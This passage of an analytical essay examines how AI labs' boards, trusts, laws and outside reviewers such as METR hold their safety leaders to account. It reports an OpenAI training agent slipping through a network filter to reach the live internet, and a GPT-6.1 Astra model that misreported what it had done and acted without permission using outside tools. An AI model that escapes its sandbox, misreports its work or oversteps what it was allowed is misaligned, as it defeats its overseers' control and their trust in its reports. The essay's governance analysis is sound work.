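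On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company wrote in its incident report, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

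This is a good example of how a written safety case can help safety staff. Once a company has written down its assumption, anyone can see when it fails, and a safety leader doesn't have to persuade anyone that the failure matters. If the decision was made this way, the document gave the safety staff influence that depended little on their reporting line. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

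There are other possible explanations for the pause. Condon noted that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, and that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Two weeks earlier, it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because of demand for Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

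Siddiqui also reported that Altman had already talked to staff about a voluntary slowdown coordinated with competitors, so the incident may have affected only the timing of the pause. But the shortage of chips alone doesn't explain the pause well, because OpenAI named a specific fault and, as IANS reported, made the restart conditional on confirming the repair and testing the system further.

A safety leader is most visible in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during testing. Jain told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when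 that might be unsafe.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the release as delayed and quoted a statement from Jain: "We have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment." Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. Zeff's account supports Ray's, because the company planned to work on safer future models instead.

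The case is decent evidence for integrating safety into research. Jain reported to a research executive, researchers found the faults, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. This counts against the expectation that the July merger would turn the safety staff into a rubber stamp.

How much this should count is unclear, because explaining the decision is different from making it, and OpenAI's framework made the chief executive or a delegate responsible for the decision. Nobody has reported whether Jain recommended shelving the model before management wanted to, or when management agreed. The timing was also convenient, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and OpenAI had already paused its frontier training for a related reason.

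The faults were also bad for business, because a model that misreports its own work and does things nobody asked for will annoy paying customers. A sales executive might have wanted to hold it back as much as a safety leader did. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, which made this one easier to give up. A harder test would be a model that customers love, that is dangerous mainly to people who aren't customers, and that has no successor close behind, but no such case is on the public record.

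In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

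If so, this is the only one of the four that did not follow a failure in the company's own training or testing, which makes it the most likely to have come from ordinary safety work. But it isn't publicly known whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval some development plans need, proposed the delay, accepted it, or had asked for a longer one. The chief executive, who announced the delay, favours slower development anyway, and a safety leader doesn't need independence to get a cautious decision from a chief executive who already wants one.

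The delay also required fairly little sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public a month before, which gave it a commercial reason to want a reputation for caution, although investors don't usually like delays. Anthropic could have had these motives and still been sincere.

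Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a smaller measure, but it may matter more to the safety leader. At the invented company Birch, the veto covered public release but not the company's own use of a model. A similar waiting period would at least give Birch's expert two weeks to object before the work began, though the expert would still need a manager who passed the objection on.

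## Accountability to boards and trusts

A safety leader whose manager won't pass on an objection needs another way to reach someone with power over that manager. That means the board of directors and, at Anthropic, also the trustees who choose most of the board. Reaching them is only useful if management is accountable to them in a stricter sense than the word usually has in company announcements.

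### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be one person or a body such as a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition isn't specific to governments.

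The consequences can be as mild as blocking or amending a decision. A forum may also leave them to somebody else, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a board that has never stopped a release may still hold management to account, provided management believes it would stop one.

Accountability differs from responsibility, because a chief executive is responsible for a release even if nobody ever asks about it. It also requires more than transparency, since people who read OpenAI's published test results can't make the company answer questions. Blame isn't accountability either, because a company can blame its head of safety for an accident without first hearing their explanation.

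Bovens traces the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I made English landholders give an account of everything they owned but didn't have to account to them. People now expect the authorities to explain themselves. A safety leader who answers only to the chief executive is still in roughly the landholders' position.

Cedar, the invented company with the leaky filter, shows the difference. Its safety leader wants three weeks to retrain the filter, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.

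| Element | Leader reports only to the chief executive | Leader also reports to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The safety leader | The safety leader and the chief executive |
| Forum | The chief executive | The board |
| Duty to explain | The leader explains the test results | The chief executive also explains the release |
| Questions | The chief executive questions the leader | Directors question both, separately if they like |
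| Judgement | The chief executive judges an objection to their own plan | The board judges the objection and the release |
| Consequences | The leader may lose a bonus or the job | The board may halt the release or replace the chief executive |

Cedar's board could also question the chief executive under the first arrangement. But it would have to learn of the objection from the chief executive, who had overridden it and, being busy, might honestly think a 3% failure rate too minor to raise with directors.

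### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI set up this committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and several of his staff, who were among the people it was meant to hold to account. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into a committee of directors without Altman and gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were technology executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026. Whether D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve is unconfirmed.

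Since the restructuring of October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's for-profit public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On paper, this is a stronger power than any that OpenAI's safety staff have over a release.

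The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This duty depends on how the mission is worded, and according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the mission.

The review's main criticism is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on both boards. In Bovens's terms, the other nine belong to both the forum and the actor it holds to account. A director who has backed a launch plan on the company's board is unlikely to find it reckless when the Foundation's board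 reviews it.

Some of this overlap is harmless, because directors who serve on both boards know the business better and most of them don't run it. Separation from management matters more, and the committee has had more of it since Altman left. But the review also lists financial ties. D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Such a holding gives D'Angelo, a member of the 2024 committee, a personal stake in how much computing OpenAI buys, though it doesn't make him a poor judge of a biological-risk evaluation.

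*OpenAI Report Card* is advocacy, and not always careful. It treats the disputed closure of the Preparedness team as settled and wrongly places it before the attack on Hugging Face. But its point about resources is sound. The agreement with California requires the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, doubted how much a handful of part-time directors could do. Without its own analysts, the committee has to rely on summaries from the people it oversees.

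Christiano's appointment adds expertise to the board, since he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and can question an evaluation in detail. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI was probably not looking only for a quiet director when it appointed him.

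There is no known public record of the committee delaying a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Beaumont's report on OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra does not mention the committee.

This silence is weak evidence. Management may drop a plan once it learns that the committee will object, so the power could work without being used in public. But a committee that never objects to anything would leave the same record. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a good standard that outsiders can't yet apply to the committee.

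The committee's powers may not be permanent either. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check is a trust that elects most of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, in consultation with the company.

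In October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty fifth seat, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. (Christiano was one of the first trustees, in 2023, so he has now served on the oversight bodies of both companies.)

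The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's securities filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive disagreed about a release, the trustees could advise and replace directors who handled the dispute badly. They could not immediately stop the release unless it depended on a Risk Report that needed their approval.

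A vacancy has recently left the trust without its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the seats as of early October, before the company's planned sale of shares to the public. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat, which left three directors on each side. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for more than four months he would have won any vote that split the board along those lines. The trustees could restore their majority whenever they agreed on a candidate, so the problem is more a failure to appoint a director than a flaw in the design.

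Anthropic promises to send the trust each Risk Report and to brief it regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. According to loops, the company must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Anthropic's trustees have the right to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. For these reviews, the company's current policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. A reviewer gets a nearly unredacted copy of the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and the company asks for comments within 30 days. The review may be public or private.

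This right partly makes up for the trustees' lack of technical training, since they can draw on the reviewer's. However, the review will normally arrive after the decision, because the chief executive and the officer approve a report before it reaches the trust. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may later require this. When the trust's own approval is necessary, the trustees could presumably wait for the review before they vote.

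### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale, describes a single special share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold it. Public shareholders will split the other 49.9%, so even together they can't outvote the founders.

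The founders have to act together. If most of them can't agree, their share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, so Dario Amodei needs at least three of the other six founders to agree with him. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg noted that the trust's share has no expiry date.

The arrangement has no expiry date, but it can still be changed. A paper that Fortune described in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The company's certificate of incorporation contained no such mechanism, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by early October. Under Anthropic's S-1 filing, employees will receive shares that carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026),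 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is strong against investors but much weaker against the people who run the company. It could withstand a shareholder who wanted to scrap a six-week delay, but perhaps not a chief executive backed by the other founders and most of the staff. The second case matters more to a safety leader in a dispute with that chief executive.

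There are several good arguments for Anthropic's arrangement. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. A listed company faces such pressure every quarter, and a founder who favours caution can resist it better with 50.1% of the votes. The founders also can't use their special share to remove the trust's directors. They would need help from employees to change the trust, and employees who joined for the sake of safety might refuse. It is also sensible to have some way of amending the trust, because otherwise nobody could correct five people who choose their own successors if they went badly wrong.

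Critics reply that all this depends on the founders remaining cautious. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund supported much of the company's February policy change but complained that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. They suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This would require few resources and would involve directors before a release instead of after it.

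Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems to describe the four trustees accurately, but it is not obviously a defect. The bank studies found that banks took less risk when more of their directors were independent, and more risk when more of them were financial experts. A former central banker who can't interpret an evaluation may still notice when a chief executive is dodging a question, and can ask for a specialist to review the evaluation. The trust would be better with one such specialist as a member, and it has a free seat.

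### The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much legal power over its chief executive as a board can have. It controlled the company outright, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on it. On 17 November, four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and co-lead of the Superalignment team. So a safety leader had a board seat and a vote on whether to keep the chief executive, which is more formal power than any reform discussed so far would give one.

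Altman's removal lasted for days. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the removal. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

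The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. In March 2024 the company reported that the review had found that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. Toner gave a different emphasis on a podcast that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors lacked the first thing Bovens requires, an honest account from the actor, and could not judge how well those processes worked.

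OpenAI's board made its own position worse. WilmerHale found that it had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The board then gave employees only one vague sentence about its reasons. That sentence had no chance of winning them over, and a better explanation might also have failed, because many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board can legally dismiss a chief executive without explaining itself to the staff, but it needs them to run the company.

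The episode is better evidence against relying on dismissal than for the common claim that boards are powerless over popular founders. Seven hundred people threatened to leave over the removal of a chief executive they admired, but it is hard to imagine them doing so over a four-week delay to one model. The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a release is far smaller than the power to fire Altman, so the committee is more likely to be able to use it. If management defied a delay, though, the directors would again have to threaten dismissal.

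At OpenAI, the chief executive and employees together overcame a board that had the legal right to make its decision. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees would have a similar power over the trust, set out in writing, so they wouldn't need to threaten a walkout.

### What a board needs to receive

Directors need direct access to the safety leader, including meetings without the chief executive, because they can't hold management to account over an objection they never hear about. A safety leader is likely to answer a question such as "did you get the time you asked for?" less candidly when the person who refused the time is listening.

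Directors also need a record of each override, including what the safety leader recommended, what management did, and why. They can learn little from a single override, because reasonable people disagree. But if management overrode seven of the last eight objections, the board should find out whether the safety leader is too cautious or management has stopped listening.

Finally, directors need a say in appointing and dismissing the head of safety. Otherwise a chief executive can remove the board's best source of information on safety just when it becomes inconvenient. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal would be enough to make the chief executive explain it beforehand.

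The table lists what the two companies are known to provide. "None known" means no such rule is publicly known, though a private one may exist.

| What directors need | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the safety leader | Committee can require reports from management; right to private meetings: none known | Regular briefings for the trust; right to private meetings: none known |
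| Record of overrides | Advisory group's reasoning is on file; duty to send each override to directors: none known | Board and trust receive internal criticism of Risk Reports; separate record of disputes between chief executive and officer: none known |
| Say in appointment and removal | None known | None known |

Anthropic discloses more about what its directors see, but they may still not learn when the officer and the chief executive disagree, because the two send the board a joint decision. If the officer argued for a month's delay and gave way after a week, the directors would receive a report that both had approved. They would learn of the argument only if somebody had included it in the written criticism.

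Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of the policy has a similar gap. Anthropic gives the board a quarterly update on all such reports and promises to tell it promptly about any that prove to be true and involve a serious safety risk. When a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, at least one director must receive it directly. The policy does not require this for reports about the chief executive.

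After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues addressed an open letter to the committee, among others, which suggests that staff see it as a real place to appeal. But an open letter is a poor substitute for meeting with the committee before a dismissal.

Either company could close part of the gap without revealing anything confidential by publishing each year how many times management overrode its safety leader and how many of those cases the directors reviewed. A count of zero could mean that management and the leader agreed or that the leader had given up objecting, but directors who had spoken privately with the leader would know which was true.

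## Accountability to the law, regulators and outside reviewers

Several laws regulate how frontier developers organise their safety work, and from 2028 one of them will require auditors to examine how much power the senior staff in charge actually have. However, no known law requires AI companies to count or publish how often management overrides a safety leader.

### What the law requires of safety posts

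California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), the framework must cover how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own procedures. The company doesn't have to put a named person in charge, so a paragraph describing a committee would probably meet the governance requirement.

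The law does make it risky for a company to ignore its written promises. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for noncompliance (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which includes a company's failure to follow its own framework. If a framework requires the head of preparedness to approve threat models, the company could face penalties for leaving that post empty. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep job titles out of the framework. A company must publish and explain material changes to the framework within 30 days, but replacing one post-holder with another usually doesn't change the text.

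New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Lawmakers then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it is unconfirmed whether that requirement survived. The final version lacks the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some parts of the act and the Attorney General will enforce others.

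Illinois went further with SB 315, which the state's House passed 110 to 0. From 2028, the bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework.

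The word "empowerment" is important because it covers more than whether somebody has the title. If Illinois auditors had visited OpenAI in late 2025, they would have found that the head of preparedness post had been empty for months, and would have had to judge whether the Safety Advisory Group and its leader had enough power to make up for the vacancy.

The law doesn't define "internal controls," though, so an auditor who reads it narrowly could conclude that a safety leader who can only give advice has enough power. The company may also redact the report before publishing it or sending it to the state. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version, although the company must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Lawyers also disagree about when the requirements take effect. DLA Piper gives 2028 as the date for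 the audits only, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives it for the framework duties as well.

There is no equivalent federal statute. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on internal roles. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must define who oversees and who manages the risks of their most capable models, who monitors that work, and who checks that the whole process is adequate. Their management bodies must also ensure that these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

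The code also describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough, in which at least one executive supports and monitors the risk work. That executive must not also be responsible for core business such as research and product development. OpenAI's merger of safety and research seems to conflict with this, but OpenAI is not necessarily in breach. Companies can comply in other ways, and OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to a different executive, though this is unconfirmed.

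| Law | Must a named person be responsible? | Must the company disclose a change of post-holder? | Who can seek or impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unconfirmed | None known | Attorney General and the new office, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, but auditors assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff | None known, though an audit may reveal it | State authorities, same amounts as New York; no private lawsuits |
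| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The code expects companies to assign roles to executives | None known | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million in penalties in Europe but $1 million for a first violation in California. In all four places the company pays, and neither its safety leader nor its chief executive is personally liable under these provisions.

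### Britain's senior managers regime

British financial law holds individuals liable. After the 2008 crisis, regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because committees had made most of the bad decisions and each member could blame the others. The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines of defence proposed a remedy, which became the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019.

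A bank can't appoint a chief executive or chief risk officer until the regulators approve the candidate. The regulators test the candidate's fitness for the job by looking at honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank draws up a map to show that the statements leave no gaps. The bank itself must certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

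A public register lists the people who hold the approved posts, so a journalist can easily look up a bank's chief risk officer. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone without approval can normally fill in for only 12 weeks. Rules like these would have made it hard to miss the long vacancy in OpenAI's preparedness post and the earlier unannounced changes in who held it.

To punish a senior manager for a bank's breach of the rules, a regulator has to prove that the breach happened, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before that provision took effect. Regulators can censure, suspend or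 ban a manager, or impose a fine with no upper limit.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 over his conduct as chief information officer of the bank TSB. TSB had moved its customer records to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts. A supplier had assured the bank in writing that it was ready, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check this. An AI safety leader who accepted a vendor's word that a sandbox was secure would be in much the same position.

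The regulator's evaluation, from December 2020, was favourable. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. But the firms were answering their own regulator about its own policy, so the figure is weak evidence by itself.

Critics point out that hardly anyone gets punished. By the usual count, regulators fined two senior managers in the regime's first seven years, Abarca and Jes Staley. Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him over misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. If a manager had a 1% chance of a fine as large as Abarca's, the expected cost would be about £800, which is trivial next to a senior banker's bonus.

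Defenders of the regime can answer that fines are its least important deterrent. They can say that a ban ends a career, and that managers who have signed a statement of responsibilities know in advance that they can't blame a committee. This is a plausible explanation of how the regime could change behaviour with few cases, but having few cases is also consistent with a regime that mostly produces paperwork. The British government seems to partly share the second view, since in July 2025 it proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms.

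### The scapegoat objection

Suppose a legislature liked the British idea and applied it to AI by making the head of safety liable. The obvious worry is that this would create a scapegoat. The argument goes like this:

1. The law punishes the safety leader when the company's model causes serious harm.
2. The safety leader can advise against a release but can't stop it.
3. So the penalty can fall on someone who opposed the release, while the person who ordered it goes free.
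4. Good candidates have other offers and will refuse a job on those terms.

Therefore, liability without authority punishes the wrong person and leaves the company with a worse safety leader.

Cautious people would be the first to refuse a safety leadership job that carried personal liability, because they take a small chance of ruin seriously. They are also the people most likely to object to an unsafe launch, so liability would strengthen the existing selection bias towards permissive candidates.

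People in American finance have argued for years about whether compliance officers should be punished personally. Investment advisers in the US must appoint a chief compliance officer to make sure the firm follows the rules. In 2015 Daniel Gallagher, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, voted against two settlements in which compliance officers paid penalties. He argued that the rule in question put the duty on the firm, and that punishing the officers would discourage others from taking ownership of compliance, for fear of being held responsible later. Another commissioner, Luis Aguilar, replied that officers who did their jobs competently and in good faith had nothing to fear.

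The commission's head of enforcement said later that year that the agency generally charged compliance officers in three situations: when they took part in the misconduct, when they misled the regulator, and when they failed wholesale to do their jobs. The first two are uncontroversial, but the third is hard to judge because a wholesale failure may look the same from outside whether the officer was lazy or had no staff.

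Thomas Haider's case counts against the objection. Haider ran compliance at MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit fined him $1 million in 2014. In a 2017 settlement that reduced the fine to $250,000, he admitted failing to cut off outlets after seeing strong signs that they were helping fraudsters. He was not a scapegoat, because he had the power to cut off the outlets and didn't use it.

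FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, wrote this distinction into its policy in a 2022 notice that put responsibility for supervision on a firm's business management. Compliance officers are liable for supervisory failures only if the firm has given them supervisory duties, and FINRA counts a lack of staff or budget in their favour. Most of the compliance officers it had charged with such failures in the preceding years were also the chief executive or president of their firm.

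The debate therefore supports the third premise, but only for people who have no power to stop anything. It provides less evidence about the fourth. Compliance officers often say in surveys that they worry about personal liability, but people who worry about a job may still take it, and there is no known good study of whether liability has made compliance officers worse.

The second premise is true of only some AI posts. OpenAI's safety staff only advise on releases, so it would be unfair to punish them for one they opposed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive, and could fairly be asked to justify approving one. OpenAI's head of safety could likewise be asked to justify allowing a training run that the new guidelines would have let them veto.

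This suggests that the duty should instead fall on whoever can override the safety leader. At Cedar, the chief executive released a model over the safety leader's objection to its leaky filter. Suppose a customer gets past the filter and uses the model's help to make a pathogen. Under a British-style duty, a regulator would ask what the chief executive knew, why the objection did not persuade them, and what else Cedar did to reduce the risk. The safety leader's memo would be the main evidence, so the chief executive could no longer ignore it without consequence, even if the safety leader never got a veto.

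The safety leader would still have their own duties, such as running honest tests and reporting the results. A leader who hid the filter's failure rate would deserve punishment.

A chief executive who is liable under the rule for ignoring warnings may prefer not to receive any, so the law would have to require the safety leader to put serious concerns in writing and the chief executive to read them. Safety leaders might object to everything to protect themselves, and then nobody could tell which objections they meant. Where a framework lets the chief executive delegate the decision, as OpenAI's does, a company could appoint a junior executive to take the blame, so the duty would have to stay with the chief executive as well, at least for choosing the delegate sensibly.

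A regulator can compare a bank's lending with that of a hundred other banks, but there is much less agreement about what a reasonable person would do with an AI model that might be able to attack a power grid. To judge whether an override was reasonable, a regulator would need experts who had seen the evidence and didn't work for the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, currently comes closest to filling this role. Its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports directly check the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve those reports.

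METR has often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized its reasoning. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of the February report about models automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly based on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the survey was small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since, including METR's own tests.

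The next Risk Report, in August, ran to 186 pages and raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the report's misalignment section for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

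If a model is safe because it is well aligned, its successor may be safe for the same reason, but if it is safe only because it isn't very capable, that reassurance no longer applies once the company builds a more capable model, which at Anthropic takes months. An officer who approved the August report on its stated grounds probably reached the right answer, but would have less reason than they thought to expect the same answer to hold for the next model.

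In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a central part of a safety leader's job, so it is useful when a well-informed outsider disagrees in public.

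All of these reviews came out months after the reports they examined, when the models were already in use, so they couldn't have helped an officer who wanted to delay a release. They can still improve the next report.

The terms of METR's work have changed quickly. In June, OpenAI had to approve METR's post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In September, METR drafted a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit (METR, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. According to 春夏冬 (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

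| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its reasoning, and a version without its usual safeguards | Communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, an interview | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off on the final text |
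| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR on automated research, November | A private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, drew on deeper access and was more heavily redacted as a result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers can't check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

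Some people don't trust METR, including Gyges (2026), who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though he conceded that he couldn't prove anyone had meant the money for METR.

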